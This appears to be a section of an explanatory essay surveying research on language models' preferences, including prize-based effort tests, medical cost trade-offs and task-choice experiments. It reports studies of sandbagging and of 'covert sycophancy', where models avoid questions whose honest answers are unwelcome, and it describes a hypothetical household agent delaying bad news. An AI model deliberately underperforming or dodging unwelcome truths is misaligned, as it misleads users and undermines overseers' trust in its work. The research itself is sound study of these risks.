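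Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model expresses indifference when it gives the same letter regardless of the order of the options. In a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always answered A, in either order. It chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders counts the constant A as a 50% preference for each option, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices much better.

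This shows that there is a real pattern behind the habit, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o values the car at exactly $3,000. If GPT-4o also answered A at $3,100, the small-improvement test would rule out equality, as it did for Sartre's student. But the fitted model would still give the car a single number.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal" or "depends" when comparing pairs of values such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers were one of these two. The researchers then compared each model's ranking of 16 values with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas.

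When Llama 3.1 405B always had to choose, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to rank values in the abstract but still had to choose in the dilemmas. Removing its weak preferences evidently left a ranking that predicted its choices better. But when models could decline in the dilemmas too, many did so nearly every time. That left too few definite choices for a reliable ranking, and the correlation often fell to zero or below.

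### Offering a model what it prefers

If a model's preferences motivate it, it should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities for policies and for saving people of different nationalities, people of different religions, and animals of different species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

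The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The instructions presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without being told which outcome each was written for.

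Zhou and Ackerman ran similar comparisons with other changes to the instructions. The table leaves out ties.

| First version of the instructions | Second version | How often the first version's entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high | Prize the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort | No such request | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" at the task | "You are skilled" at the task | 61.2% |
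| Winning funds a harmful cause | No sponsor or cause | 40.5% |

The preferred prize made no detectable difference. The margin of error runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible, but it would be much smaller than the effect of asking for effort. Larger gaps in utility between the prizes didn't help either. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated prize. The result on essays was the same when the models could reason before writing.

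The models may not have believed the prizes were real. But they had no more reason to believe the harmful causes were real, and those did make their work worse. This only partly answers the objection, because safety training might make a model respond to any mention of a harmful cause, real or not.

The models may also have preferences but perform equally well regardless, just as a surgeon with strong views about charities may operate with the same care whichever one the hospital supports. Developers would welcome that result. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that they did not test the most advanced models and that preferences might affect behaviour in other settings.

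Language models' preferences predict their behavior in some settings. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked whether preferences could lead a model to sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it can. They found that models' preferences among entities matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusing requests. The effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A model's ranking of charities could therefore matter much more to a donor who asks where to give than to someone who wants a letter translated.

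### Choosing a task and then doing it

Economists distinguish what people say they would choose from what they choose when the choice has consequences for them. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied the distinction to language models by comparing their answers to general questions with their choices in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the scenarios were still hypothetical. For example, a model can say it would divert a runaway trolley without having to do so.

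They instead gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and made them start on the one they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, some were creative, such as inventing metaphors, and others were questions like those on the website Quora or samples of professional work. The researchers stopped the professional tasks early to save money, but the models had no information about this when they chose.

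Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly all models most preferred questions that called for the kind of writing they produce when free to write anything. Among professional tasks, they ranked technical and scientific work highest and real estate lowest. As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had fewer circular preferences.

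The result that matters most for users is that models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect at −310 Elo, the unit of chess ratings, while holding other features of the question constant. The corresponding probability is

1/(1 + 10^(310/400)) ≈ 14%

So given a choice between such a question and an otherwise similar one at the baseline level, a model would choose the first only about one time in seven. The estimate relies on the models' own labels for the questions' features, and the models agreed only moderately on those labels. But all 20 models showed the same aversion.

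Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because a user never sees the question the model passed over. Most chatbots have little opportunity to avoid questions because they have to answer whatever they are asked, but an agent that decides the order of its own work has more. If the restorer loses the watch, the household agent might answer the daughter's other messages before the one about it. The experiment measured which questions models chose, not how truthfully they answered the ones they disliked, so it doesn't show whether the agent would also be less honest when it answered that message.

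### The costs a model reports and the costs it acts on

A developer might ask a model how it weighs different outcomes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared such reports with models' decisions about simplified medical cases. For each patient, they asked a model for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

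Together, the two answers reveal something about the model's priorities. Suppose it puts the probability of heart disease at 30% and rules the disease out when it could have diagnosed it. If it is minimising expected cost, then

0.3 × cost of a missed illness ≤ 0.7 × cost of a false alarm

so a missed illness counts at most 2.3 times as much as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues allowed for some randomness in the choices and fitted costs to many such decisions. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the ones that different sets of costs implied.

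| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the instructions gave the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because they were fitted to the same decisions they are used to explain, but the reported costs did badly even allowing for that. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's reported costs matched fewer decisions than picking one of the three actions at random, which would match about a third. The reported costs generally overstated how much more weight the models' decisions gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm.

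Telling a model which costs to use only partly worked. Its fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes they moved in the wrong direction.

The fitted costs also changed when the instructions included a probability. Some models deferred almost every decision without one, as if deferring had almost no cost, but made more diagnoses when given one, as if that cost had risen. This happened even though the patients were the same and no one had mentioned costs. As a result, the original fitted costs were a fair guide to how much a model would improve if given new costs (a correlation of 0.56), but not if given accurate probabilities (−0.26).

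### Judging a system by its utilities

Utilities sometimes carry over from one setting to another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had language models play three games in which a player's own gain can conflict with other players' gains and with the environment. They also gave the models 15 standard tests of preferences about such trade-offs. The tests didn't consistently predict how the models played, but a behavioural model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others.

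Abels and colleagues estimated both what a player valued and how far ahead it planned. A player that contributes little to a common fund may not care about the others, or it may be considering only the current round. A utility function fitted without this distinction would represent short-sightedness as selfishness and predict behavior poorly in a game where planning matters less.

The donation advice and the failed prizes are compatible if a utility function summarises how a model makes one kind of decision. Advising a donor involves ranking possible recipients, which is close to the comparisons that produced the utilities. Writing an essay doesn't require a model to choose between outcomes, and a prize for the best essay affects the writing only if something in the model connects the two. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

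If a developer finds that a model ranks lives by nationality, the model will probably give similar answers to similar questions. That is a good reason to test any product in which the model compares people, such as one that advises an aid agency. The developer should present the model with the agency's actual decisions, change only the nationalities, and check whether the recommendations change. The finding doesn't justify multiplying any of the measured values by ten, or claiming that the model would let ten Americans die.

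The failed prizes also don't prove that the ranking is harmless. Zhou and Ackerman measured writing quality, and a model could write equally good reports for every client while recommending aid for the wrong people.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two models by their utilities is also problematic because the questions don't specify what the world is like beforehand. A model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to news of a cure, even if it cares about cancer patients as much as another model does.

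Changing a model's utilities doesn't necessarily change its behavior. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. On new questions that asked it to choose between two descriptions, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But on open-ended questions, it named the option to which it assigned the highest utility only 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before the training.

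The most useful evidence about the household agent would come from simulated houses that look like real jobs, not from questionnaires. To test whether the agent favours the daughter's brother, a developer could swap the siblings' names and see who gets the furniture. To test whether it puts off bad news, the developer could have the restorer lose the watch and record how long the agent takes to tell the daughter.
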